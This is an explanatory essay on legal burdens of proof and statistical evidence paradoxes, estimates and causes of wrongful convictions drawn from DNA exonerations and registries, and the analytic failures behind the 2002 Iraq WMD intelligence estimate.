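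Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, therefore also consider practical reasons for distrusting statistics. The most convincing is the effect on behaviour. If the rodeo can win against anyone who attended, a spectator is liable whether or not he pays, so he has no legal reason to pay. A prisoner who knows that the state will convict everyone in the yard likewise gains nothing by refusing to join in. This is a good reason for courts to want evidence that depends on what the defendant did. But it can't fully explain people's intuitions, because people are also reluctant to rely on statistics outside the law. For example, few people would claim to know before a lottery draw that a ticket will lose, however long the odds.

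The philosopher Martin Smith proposed another answer, called normic support. Evidence gives a claim this support if it would be abnormal for the evidence to be true and the claim false, and would need more explanation than if both were true. If a witness says the bus was blue but it was red, that needs an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If a spectator at the rodeo turns out to have paid, that needs no explanation, since 499 people did.

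Smith thinks that a DNA match from a database search lacks normic support, presumably because a coincidental match needs no special explanation. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that almost all other evidence used at trial would then lack it too. That seems right, because it is also an ordinary coincidence when an honest witness mistakes one man for another who looks like him. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, goes further and argues that normic support doesn't explain at all why people are reluctant to rely on statistics.

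### The probabilist reply

One answer from defenders of probability thresholds is that the 80% figure for the blue bus is too high. A plaintiff would normally look for timetables, drivers' records or damage to a bus, and if she offers none of these, the fact-finder may suspect that they would hurt her case. This answer works for the blue bus but not for the other two cases, which stipulate that nobody could find more evidence.

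Some probabilists accept the surprising verdicts instead. They argue that people trust eyewitnesses too much and statistics too little. Research on lineups gives them some support, but they still have to defend convicting all 100 prisoners.

A third approach keeps probabilities but gives up the fixed threshold. Abrams, in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, argues that a juror should consider the probabilities of guilt that other reasonable people might hold as well as her own. A juror who is 95% sure might then acquit because she sees that someone could reasonably start with a lower prior and remain in doubt. This fits the phrase "reasonable doubt" well, but it doesn't help with the prison yard case, where every reasonable person should arrive at 99%.

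### Two elements at 70%

Another problem arises because courts apply the standard to each element of a claim. Suppose a patient must prove that her doctor was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. The jury thinks each is 70% likely. She has proved both elements by a preponderance, so she should win. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is:

*0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49*

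If a plaintiff must prove two independent elements and each is 70% likely to be true, the probability that both are true is 49%, so her whole claim is more likely false than true. With a third independent element at 70%, the probability falls to 34%. The problem also affects criminal trials, because the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. If three independent elements are each 91% likely to be true, the probability that all three are true is only 75%.

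The elements of a claim are often not independent. For example, a mistake serious enough to count as careless may also be more likely to cause an injury. Depending on how they are related, two elements that are each 70% likely can have a joint probability anywhere from 40% to 70%. Jurors could avoid the problem by judging the claim as a whole, but then a plaintiff could prove every element and still lose.

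Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that a civil court should compare the plaintiff's account with each specific alternative, rather than with 50%. In the patient's case, the four possibilities are:

| | Caused the injury | Did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was careless | 49% | 21% |
| Doctor was not careless | 21% | 9% |

Under Cheng's method, the patient wins because her account is more than twice as likely as any other. But the other three situations have a combined probability of 51%, and the doctor shouldn't have to pay in any of them. The method removes the paradox only because it doesn't add their probabilities together.

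Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo abandon thresholds. In their theory, relative plausibility, a civil fact-finder compares the two sides' explanations and chooses the better one. In a criminal trial, the jury should convict if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that includes innocence. The theory fits the evidence that jurors think in stories. It also suggests why the rodeo should lose, since its attendance figures don't explain what this spectator did. In *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (2018), Pardo and Allen attribute the conjunction problem to applying the burden of proof to individual elements, and maintain that none of their critics has a better account.

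Relative plausibility probably describes what jurors do better than multiplication does, but as a standard it is vague on the point that most needs to be clear, which is how unlikely an innocent explanation must be before it stops being plausible. Wittlin (2019), in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that it shares several of the faults Allen and Pardo find in probability thresholds. Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, argue that it does not escape the conjunction problem. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, accepts it as a description of fact-finding but thinks it is compatible with probability theory, which could provide the missing measure of how plausible an explanation is.

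### Effects on future conduct

Under all these theories, the question is how strong the evidence is that this defendant did what the other side alleges. The economist and lawyer Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the standard should depend on how it will affect people's behaviour. The paper compares setting the standard to deciding when to treat patients. Doctors consider what the treatment does for the sick, what it does to the healthy and what else is available. They would not rely on a slogan about how many healthy people may suffer side effects to save one sick person.

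A legal penalty discourages harmful acts only to the extent that committing them makes the penalty more likely. As Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, explains, deterrence is therefore greatest when the gap between the chances of correct and incorrect punishment is widest. Suppose the penalty is $10,000, and a court can choose among three rules with these invented effects:

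| Evidence required | Chance of penalty if guilty | Chance of penalty if innocent | Expected saving from obeying the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 40% | 1% | $3,900 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | $6,000 |
| Weak | 85% | 35% | $5,000 |

The weak rule punishes the most offenders, but it deters less than the moderate one because it also punishes so many innocent people.

Under the moderate rule, however, an innocent person whose conduct could look harmful faces an expected penalty of $1,000, compared with $100 under the strict rule, and may stop doing something useful to avoid it. A surgeon might refuse difficult operations, for instance. Kaplow calls this chilling. The strict rule is better if the useful activity is valuable enough, even though it deters less harm, but a weaker standard may be justified if nobody loses much by giving up the activity. These considerations have little to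 do with whether the probability in a particular case is above 50%.

The cost formula could include these effects by counting chilling as a harm of false convictions and lost deterrence as a harm of false acquittals. But the effects come from what people expect courts to do in general, so a juror can't work them out from the case in front of her. Legislatures and appeals courts are in a better position to consider them. So are employers deciding what evidence they need before firing someone, one of Kaplow's examples.

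Kaplow's approach requires hard-to-obtain estimates of how many people a rule would deter from harmful conduct and how many it would discourage from legitimate conduct. It could also justify penalising people who are probably innocent, if doing so prevented enough harm. That may be tolerable when the penalty is a small fine, but it is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison.

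## How often are innocent people convicted, and what went wrong in the DNA cases?

If jurors convicted only when guilt was at least 91% likely, and judged that probability perfectly, no more than 9% of the people they convicted would be innocent. The real share could be higher, because jurors misjudge evidence, or lower, because many cases are much stronger than the standard requires.

In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this figure "silly". It came from dividing the number of known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and car theft. The calculation also counts as guilty every innocent prisoner who has not been exonerated. Researchers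 have tried three better methods.

### Death sentences

American prisoners on death row get far more scrutiny than other prisoners. They nearly always have lawyers, courts review their cases repeatedly, and officials are anxious not to execute an innocent person. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

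Gross and colleagues studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. This figure understates how many were innocent, partly because many had arrived on death row recently and exoneration takes about ten years on average. Another 36% had left death row with a lesser sentence, usually life in prison. Once these prisoners no longer faced execution, people mostly stopped looking for errors in their cases, and their exoneration rate fell to about an eighth of its earlier level.

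The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Suppose 100 prisoners arrive on death row, and the authorities exonerate one in the first ten years. They then move 49 to ordinary prisons, and exonerate one of the remaining 50 in the next ten years. A simple count gives an exoneration rate of 2%. But the chance of exoneration was 1% in the first decade and 2% in the second, so for a prisoner who stayed the full twenty years it would be:

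*1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 3%*

Applied to the real data, the method gives 4.1% after 21.4 years on death row, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which Gross and colleagues doubt. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent, and those given a lesser sentence were probably more likely to be, because judges who doubt a conviction often spare the prisoner's life. Nearly three times as many prisoners got a lesser sentence as were executed, so 4.1% is probably an underestimate. The method also counts everyone still on death row after 21.4 years as guilty.

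A few exonerated prisoners may have been guilty. One such case was known by 2014, apparently that of Timothy Hennis, the sergeant whom a court-martial convicted after a jury had acquitted him. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

### Stored evidence in Virginia

From 1973 to 1987, Mary Jane Burton, an analyst at Virginia's forensic laboratory, and colleagues she had trained attached swabs and pieces of stained clothing to their case files. The state destroyed almost all its other forensic evidence from those years, but these samples survived. After several helped clear prisoners, in 2005 the governor ordered the laboratory to test the rest.

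Most DNA testing after a conviction begins with a prisoner who claims to be innocent. Virginia tested samples whether or not anyone had made such a claim, so its results are much better for estimating how often innocent people are convicted. *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017) focused on 430 convictions involving a sexual assault, of which 231 had usable test results. In 29 of those 231 (12.6%), the DNA excluded the convicted person in a way that supported a claim of innocence. After adjusting for differences between the cases with and without usable results, the researchers estimated a rate of 11.6%.

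DNA that excludes someone doesn't always show that he is innocent. In one of the rape cases, a co-defendant had testified that both men took part, and a urologist had said that the man excluded by DNA might have been impotent at the time, so his DNA could be missing even if he was guilty. The researchers learned this only from the court file, and similar discoveries led them to reclassify 14 convictions they had counted as probably wrongful. They couldn't find the files for seven others, so they call 11.6% a possible upper bound.

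In *Comment*, a note on the Virginia study, Gross (2017) gives another reason the figure may be too high. Police may have obtained many convictions without sending anything to the laboratory, and a smaller share of those defendants may have been innocent. The crimes also date from before DNA testing, which would now clear many of the same suspects before trial.

### Asking prisoners

Researchers have also anonymously surveyed people entering one American state's prisons about their part in the crime for which they were most recently convicted. The survey excluded death-penalty cases. From the answers, the researchers estimated that 6% were wrongly convicted, with estimates ranging from 2% for drink-driving to 40% for rape.

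The survey's obvious weakness is that prisoners may lie. The researchers compared some of the answers with prison records and used a statistical model to estimate that false or implausible claims of innocence occurred in 2% of cases. But no record can confirm that a particular prisoner is innocent. The figure for rape is especially hard to interpret, because many of the men who claimed innocence probably admitted having sex but said it was consensual, and such a man could sincerely believe he is innocent and be wrong. The survey's great advantage is that it covers ordinary crimes, which hardly anyone reinvestigates.

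### Why no single rate covers all crimes

These estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of convictions. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder case on evidence so weak that they would drop a burglary case, which would make false convictions more common for murder. Among convicted murderers, innocent people are probably more common among those who were not sentenced to death, because jurors with lingering doubts tend to choose life imprisonment.

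Gross thinks the research is converging on a false conviction rate between 1% and 5% for serious felonies in the United States. American courts convict about a million people of felonies each year, so a rate of 2% would mean 20,000 false convictions a year. The National Registry of Exonerations, which tries to record every known exoneration in the country, lists 3,797 since 1989.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for false acquittals, but they can't outnumber acquittals. Garrett's *Judging Innocence* cites government figures for the 75 largest American counties in 2002, where courts acquitted about 2% of rape defendants and 4% of murder defendants. The rape figure is low mainly because only 8% of those cases went to trial. Of the murder cases, 39% went to trial, but most of those trials ended in a conviction. Prosecutors or judges dismissed the charges against another 24% of rape defendants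 and 13% of murder defendants before trial, and some of them were presumably guilty too.

Convicting the wrong person usually leaves a guilty one free. West and Meterko (2016), in *Innocence Project*, reviewed 325 DNA exonerations for the New York organisation of that name, which represents prisoners who say they are innocent. Investigators had identified the real culprit in nearly half the cases. Courts had convicted 68 of these culprits of 142 later violent crimes, including 34 killings.

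### The DNA cases and the rest

DNA exonerations are the best evidence of what goes wrong, because the convicted person's innocence is seldom in doubt. Garrett studied the first 200 in the United States. The table compares those cases with the Innocence Project's list and with the wider registries that Toglia and colleagues describe. A dash means the source gives no comparable figure.

| | First 200 DNA cases, to 2007 | 325 DNA cases, to 2014 | All 3,797 US cases since 1989 | 420 cases, England and Wales | 15 cases, Netherlands |
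|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identification | 79% | 72% | 27% | – | 7% |
| Forensic evidence | 57% | 47% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| False confession | 16% | 27% | 13% | 18% | 47% |
| Informants | 18% | 15% | – | – | – |
| Perjury or false accusation | – | – | 65% | – | 27% |
| Official misconduct | – | – | 61% | 28% | 0% |

(Toglia and colleagues print 61.6% for American official misconduct, but their own count of 2,306 cases out of 3,797 gives 60.7%.)

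Some of the differences come from definitions. Garrett counted a confession only if the person admitted the crime itself. Including 13 cases of other incriminating remarks would raise his figure from 16% to 22%. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University also finds false confessions in at least 22% of the 455 DNA exonerations in its database.

The National Registry counts 644 exonerations involving DNA, many more than Duke does. The Registry's count is probably higher because it includes cases in which DNA was only part of the new evidence. The Innocence Project lists a case only if DNA was central to proving innocence.

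### How the type of crime changes the ranking

About 91% of the Innocence Project's cases involved a sexual assault. A rape victim usually survives and has often seen her attacker, so she can identify the wrong man. When the victim was murdered, police don't have her identification and may rely more on confessions and informants. Garrett found false confessions in 6% of the rape cases and 41% of the cases in which the victim was both raped and murdered.

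Killings make up a larger share of the Innocence Project's cases with convictions from 1996 onwards than of its earlier cases, and false confessions rose to 39% of cases. Flawed forensic evidence fell to 20%, probably because laboratories now use DNA before trial in many cases where they once compared hairs.

The National Registry also includes drug offences, fraud and crimes that never happened, such as invented child abuse. If there was no crime, nobody can have mistaken an innocent person for the culprit, but someone may well have lied. The registry's "perjury or false accusation" category doesn't reliably separate lies from mistakes, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how often witnesses lied. The English registry avoids this problem by recording only whether the misleading evidence came from the alleged victim or another witness.

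Official misconduct is especially common in murder cases. The National Registry found it in 79% of the 85 homicide exonerations of 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities*. It found misconduct in at least 104 of all 147 exonerations that year, which implies a rate of about 60% for other crimes. The Death Penalty Information Center ranks misconduct as the leading cause of wrongful death sentences and false forensic evidence as the third.

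In both the United States and England, flawed forensic evidence is more common in women's cases than in men's (40% against 28% in the United States). The type of crime may explain this too. Many of the women were accused of harming children or patients, as Sally Clark and Lucia de Berk were, and the main question in such cases is often medical.

### How the route to discovery changes the ranking

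Robberies by strangers probably produce many mistaken identifications, but robbers rarely leave DNA that could expose the mistake. These errors are therefore much less likely to appear in the lists than the same errors in rape cases.

Once DNA has cleared a prisoner, his lawyers have less reason to find out what else went wrong. Lawyers without DNA evidence have to investigate more deeply, and they may discover that a witness lied or that police hid a document. West and Meterko don't count misconduct by prosecutors, because it is hard to define and even harder to discover. So the dashes in the DNA columns don't show that officials behaved better in those cases.

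Who investigates an old conviction may also affect whether errors are found. About 110 American prosecutors' offices now have conviction integrity units, which re-examine their own office's old cases. These units have produced more than 600 exonerations in the past decade, including 62 that they helped to secure in 2024. A unit inside the office is better placed than a prisoner's lawyer to find a document that prosecutors never disclosed.

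Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. In England and Wales, inadequate disclosure of evidence is the most common factor, at 35%. Without the Post Office cases, it falls to 18% and official misconduct becomes the most common, at 36%. The Dutch registry records no official misconduct, but the European database that supplies its figures records it in 17% of cases. There are only 15 Dutch cases, taken from public sources, so any misconduct may have gone unreported.

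### Informants and hidden evidence

A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who says that the defendant confessed to him in custody. Informants often hope for a shorter sentence or other favours, so they have a reason to lie. Garrett found false testimony from informants or supposed accomplices in 35 of the 200 cases, including 23 with a jailhouse informant. Jailhouse informants testified in six of the 14 cases that ended in a death sentence.

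In three cases, the informant or co-defendant was himself the culprit. One of these men testified for the prosecution against Ron Williamson, whom an Oklahoma court sentenced to death. DNA testing cleared Williamson in 1999.

None of the exonerated prisoners had argued on appeal that a jailhouse informant invented a confession, presumably because they couldn't prove it. When an informant invents a conversation in a cell, the only evidence is his word against the defendant's, and the jury may already suspect the defendant of murder. A false identification, by contrast, can leave traces, such as an earlier description that doesn't fit the defendant.

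Official misconduct often consists of withholding evidence that would help the defence. In a Pennsylvania murder case, the defendant, Dennis, said he was on a bus at the time of the killing and saw a woman he knew. She remembered seeing him, but later in the day. Prosecutors had a receipt that supported his timing but didn't disclose it. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, though the dissenting judges thought it hard to dismiss three eyewitnesses who had identified him.

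However, three witnesses can all be wrong, especially if they saw the same biased lineup or talked to each other. West and Meterko found 29 DNA exonerations in which at least three witnesses had picked the innocent person.

### From a common factor to a cause

A factor can be common in wrongful convictions without making them more likely. Before DNA testing, most convictions for rape by a stranger probably relied on the victim's identification, right or wrong. Without a comparison group, researchers therefore learn little about how dangerous such evidence is from finding it in most wrongful rape convictions.

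Gould, Carrano and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Erroneous Convictions*, compared 260 wrongful convictions with 200 "near misses", in which prosecutors charged an innocent person but a court acquitted him or the charges were dropped. All the cases involved violent felonies. According to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, ten factors made a conviction more likely:

- the defendant was young
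- he had a criminal record
- the state had a punitive culture
- the prosecution's case was weak
- the defence was weak
- a member of the defendant's family testified for him
- a witness honestly misidentified him
- someone other than an eyewitness lied
- forensic evidence was misinterpreted at trial
- the prosecution withheld evidence

Surprisingly, innocent defendants were more likely to be convicted when the prosecution's case was weak, perhaps because a case with little evidence of any kind also contains little that could clear the defendant. The factors on the list are correlations, not established causes. For example, a mother's testimony probably doesn't get her son convicted, but a defendant who calls his mother may have no better alibi.

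False confessions, the defendant's race and errors by officials in general were about equally common in both groups. Gould and colleagues suggest that these factors make an innocent person more likely to be charged, but not more likely to be convicted once charged. The study's data can't confirm the first part, because everyone in the study had been charged. The second part is hard to reconcile with the evidence that confessions sway jurors. In some near misses, a DNA test or the discovery of the real culprit may have ended the case before a jury heard the confession.

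### Tunnel vision

A panel of experts also studied 39 of the cases in detail. Gould and colleagues concluded that tunnel vision connected many of the errors and made them worse. Investigators with tunnel vision concentrate on building a case against one suspect and disregard evidence that points elsewhere, so an early mistake affects how they interpret everything that follows.

In the Schiedam Park murder case in the Netherlands, an innocent man confessed after coercive questioning, and the investigation concentrated on him. Every court that heard the case convicted him. He spent four years in prison before the real killer confessed and was matched to DNA from the scene. Dutch police now assign someone in every serious investigation to argue against the leading theory.

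Even a DNA test may not prevent a wrongful conviction. West and Meterko found 28 cases in which DNA results before the trial pointed to innocence, but somebody explained them away. Jeffrey Deskovic's prosecutor, for example, suggested that the DNA came from a boyfriend of the victim.

Tunnel vision is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, because detectives also focus on one suspect when he is guilty. Every defendant in the study was innocent, so it can't show how often focusing on one suspect leads to the right person. But it suggests why several kinds of bad evidence often appear together in one case. If police believe a suspect is guilty, that belief can influence a witness, an informant and a laboratory examiner, and a jury may take their agreement as independent confirmation.

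### Why appeals missed the errors

Garrett found written appeal decisions for 133 of the first 200 people cleared by DNA. Courts had granted 18 of the 133 (14%) a new trial before DNA proved their innocence, but new juries convicted 12 of those 18 again. Another 93 of the 133 got no relief of any kind. The figure of 28 people in Toglia and colleagues comes from applying the 14% to all 200.

The DNA exonerations understate how often appeals free innocent people, because someone freed on appeal doesn't need a DNA test and so never appears among them. Garrett therefore matched the exonerated prisoners who had not been sentenced to death with others convicted of the same crimes in the same states and years. Courts reversed 9% of the exonerated prisoners' convictions and 10% of the others'. Some of the others may also have been innocent, but there is no sign that the judges could tell who was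 innocent.

The prisoners seldom managed to challenge the evidence used to convict them. Of 20 who had confessed falsely and whose cases had written decisions, ten claimed that police had coerced them or violated their rights during questioning, and all ten lost. Nobody won a new trial by arguing that an identification procedure had been unfairly suggestive. Twenty prisoners asked courts to free them because of new evidence of innocence, and all of them failed. Most of the others probably had no such evidence until DNA testing became available.

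Judges could also uphold a conviction despite accepting that there had been an error, if they thought it had made no difference to the verdict. This happened to 21 of the 133. In Larry Holdren's case, a federal appeals court called false testimony about hairs harmless even though an early DNA test had contradicted it. This reasoning is circular when the remaining evidence is also wrong, because judges are then relying on mistaken evidence to dismiss the error.

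The US Supreme Court refused to hear 30 petitions from these prisoners. It did hear the case of Larry Youngblood, who complained that police had failed to preserve biological evidence properly, and it ruled against him in 1988. In 2000, better technology allowed the degraded samples to be tested, and the results cleared him.

### Reviewing a closed case

England's Criminal Cases Review Commission can investigate a case again, which an appeal court usually can't do. Prisoners can apply after their ordinary appeals have failed, even if they pleaded guilty. The commission can send a case back to the appeal court if it sees a "real possibility" that the court will overturn the conviction. More than half the overturned convictions in the British registry were in cases the commission had sent back.

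The Criminal Cases Review Commission has to predict how the Court of Appeal would decide a case, and critics say this makes it too cautious. It failed to identify several convictions that courts later overturned, including that of Andrew Malkinson, whom DNA evidence helped clear in 2023. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is now considering whether the review commission's role should change.

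Dutch law also requires new evidence to reopen a case, and volunteers sometimes produce it by running experiments. In one case, a court convicted a man of murdering his neighbour and setting fire to her house, largely because his DNA was under her fingernail. He said she had scratched him two weeks earlier and then repaired her broken gel nail. Experts thought his DNA was unlikely to have lasted that long and survived the fire.

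Researchers at Project Reasonable Doubt, which investigates closed cases with students, wondered whether the gel had sealed the DNA inside. They put donors' blood under four students' fingernails, covered the nails with gel, and found the donors' DNA in six of eight samples two weeks later. The result makes an explanation that experts had thought unlikely much more plausible, but it doesn't show that the man is innocent.

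## How do intelligence analysts judge an adversary's intent, and why did they fail on Iraq?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had biological weapons, was producing chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March. Searchers then found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical ones and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. These findings appear in the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong.

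The analysts had something like the tunnel vision of police who settle on a suspect too early. But their job was harder than a jury's. A hostile government employs people to hide its secrets and plant false clues, and analysts can't call its ministers as witnesses. Policymakers often want to know what that government will do next year, which it may not have decided. And while a court can acquit if the evidence is too thin, a government that waits for proof that an attack is coming may get it only when the attack begins.

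### Capability and intention

An adversary's capability is what it could do, and its intention is what it plans to do. The political scientist Jervis (2010) points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* that analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but intentions may exist in only a few people's heads and can change quickly. Analysts who know little about an adversary's capability are tempted to infer it from the adversary's intention, and vice versa. After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts mostly had to estimate Saddam Hussein's weapons from what they assumed he wanted, according to FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011).

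In a 1970 book, Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that a signal is easy to send, while an index is too burdensome, or too much a part of how a state works, to fake. A promise of peace is a signal. A government planning an attack will make that promise about as readily as one that isn't, so the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moving blood supplies to the border is closer to an index, because few governments would do it unless they expected casualties.

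A government can fake even a clue that takes large resources to produce, if it is willing to commit them. After landing in Normandy in June 1944, the Allies kept dropping two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and 19 German divisions stayed near Calais, where their commanders expected the real invasion.

Observers also disagree about what counts as an index. Someone who thinks leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home will see riots in an adversary's cities as a warning, and someone who doesn't will ignore them. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 documents on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders gave a lot of weight to their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence agencies preferred to study weapons, on which they had collected the most data. She did not try to determine which group was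 more accurate.

### The October 2002 estimate

The Iraq estimate was partly a reaction to an earlier mistake. In 1990, American agencies had seen no organised nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large programme that was much closer to success than almost anyone had expected. Iraq then hid documents and equipment from inspectors. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect, given this history, that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. But analysts came to presume that it did, and reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that it did not.

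In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But an army centre that specialised in conventional weapons missed the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied and said the tubes would make poor rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

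Everyone agreed that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and many analysts concluded from this that Iraq had bought them for that purpose. The Department of Energy rejected that conclusion but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The reports about Niger turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

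Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. German intelligence controlled access to him. The one American who met him left with doubts, and analysts in Washington received only summaries of German summaries. According to Jervis, some of the CIA officers responsible for checking sources thought the analysts could best judge him by whether his story fitted their other information. His story did fit, possibly because he had researched the subject on the internet.

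Curveball's story about biological weapons also led chemical weapons analysts to raise their estimates. They said Iraq might have as much as 500 tons of chemical agent, although no earlier estimate had gone above 100. FPRI reports that the new maximum came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war, not from new information. Jervis defends part of this reasoning, because a government making one forbidden weapon is more likely to be making others. But the estimates depended on each other, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

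In 2004, the nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved a report criticising the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. They found that the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts built each judgment on earlier ones and forgot how uncertain those were.

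Suppose it is 80% likely that Iraq kept its weapons scientists working. If it did, it is 80% likely that they made a chemical agent, and if they made one, it is 80% likely that the army loaded it into shells. The probability that Iraq has loaded shells by this route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who layers these judgments, treating the first two as settled, will report 80%.

### Finding nothing

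Analysts knew they had seen much less than a full weapons programme, but they assumed Iraq was hiding the rest. Almost no evidence could disprove this theory. In one memo, the CIA took inspectors' years of fruitless searches as a sign that the biological weapons plants were well hidden. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story.

A failed search can't make it more likely that Iraq had weapons. Suppose a search would find them 30% of the time if they existed. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.7. After ten independent searches the combined ratio is about 0.03, which would reduce a 90% probability of weapons to about 20%. If Iraq could hide weapons so well that no search would ever succeed, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 90%. Real searches are not independent, because one good hiding method could defeat them all, so the true reduction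 should be smaller. But the analysts should have asked how well Iraq would have had to hide its weapons for every search to fail.

Analysts also paid little attention to people who should have known about any weapons but knew of none. In 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Analysts made little use of his account in their assessments. Jervis thinks CIA officers were unlikely to ask sources what they had *not* seen, or to pass on the answer. Analysts also gave too little weight to what was missing from the reports, such as the safety measures that a mobile germ factory would need.

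UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had time to follow up only half of the British leads. They found nothing at a site that was supposed to be important for biological weapons, and they saw the aluminium tubes in use as rocket parts. Even so, neither American nor British agencies reassessed their conclusions. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry into British intelligence called the lack of interest "odd".

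### Why Saddam Hussein behaved suspiciously

If Saddam had no weapons, his behaviour made little sense to outsiders, because full cooperation with inspectors might have ended the sanctions on Iraq and saved his government. Charles Duelfer, who led the American weapons search, concluded in 2004 that Saddam wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to fear that he still had the weapons. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam wanted the UN to believe, correctly, that he had given them up, so that it would lift sanctions and he could later restart his programmes. By late 2002 Saddam had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack.

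Other suspicious behaviour came from fear of Saddam or his senior officials. According to Jervis, Iraqi scientists wouldn't account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and didn't want him to find out. The WMD Commission reports that the lead production engineer for the rockets tightened the specifications because he feared being blamed for rejected tubes or parts. English judges warn jurors that people may lie for reasons other than guilt, and the same warning would have helped the analysts.

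### Reasonable but too certain

Jervis argues that even careful analysts should have concluded in 2002 that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical weapons. Saddam had built such weapons before, had used poison gas and had good reasons to want more. The truth sounded absurd, and nobody proposed it at the time, not even opponents of the war. Jervis thinks the analysts were far too certain, but that their main mistake was not making clear how much their conclusion depended on Saddam's past rather than on recent reports. They did this partly because they didn't realise it themselves. They would not have thought of poison gas if they had intercepted the same ambiguous military messages in Canada.

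The WMD Commission accepts that the suspicion was reasonable but thinks the agencies should have come much closer to the truth. Jervis's defence is most convincing for chemical weapons. It is weaker for the nuclear programme, because two agencies judged the tubes correctly from the information available. Jervis himself suggests that the CIA would have been much less definite if a different analyst had examined the tubes.

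Hindsight makes the failure on Iraq hard to judge. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, points out that few people would have noticed the overconfidence if the weapons had existed. The same methods may often produce correct estimates that nobody investigates. But some warnings were obvious at the time. In 2016, Britain's Chilcot inquiry found that the intelligence service MI6 had judged a source's description of glass spheres filled with poison gas to be credible, even though it had noticed that they resembled a weapon in the action film *The Rock*.

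### Political pressure

Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, used the intelligence to argue for war, so many people suspected that analysts had told them what they wanted to hear. The WMD Commission found no evidence of this, and the analysts it interviewed all denied changing their judgments under pressure. But they might have denied it even if it had happened. When a Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, the head of a CIA review, that the investigators couldn't find anyone who had felt pressure, Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," according to Jervis.

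FPRI argues that political pressure influenced the estimates. Until mid-2002, analysts were candid about how little they knew. As their governments began to seek public support for a war, the estimates became more alarming and lost many of their caveats. When one CIA officer tried to pursue reports from Iraq's foreign minister that there were no mobile biological weapons plants, a colleague told him, "It's about regime change." The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes more cautiously that the shift suggests undue influence but doesn't prove it.

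Jervis replies that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons programmes. The CIA had reached its view of the tubes in 2001, before there was much pressure. American agencies also resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. These comparisons show that analysts didn't need pressure to believe in the weapons. They don't explain as well why the analysts became so certain, or why they didn't reconsider when inspectors found nothing. Jervis suspects that by then the analysts had realised the war would happen whatever they said and had stopped examining the evidence carefully.

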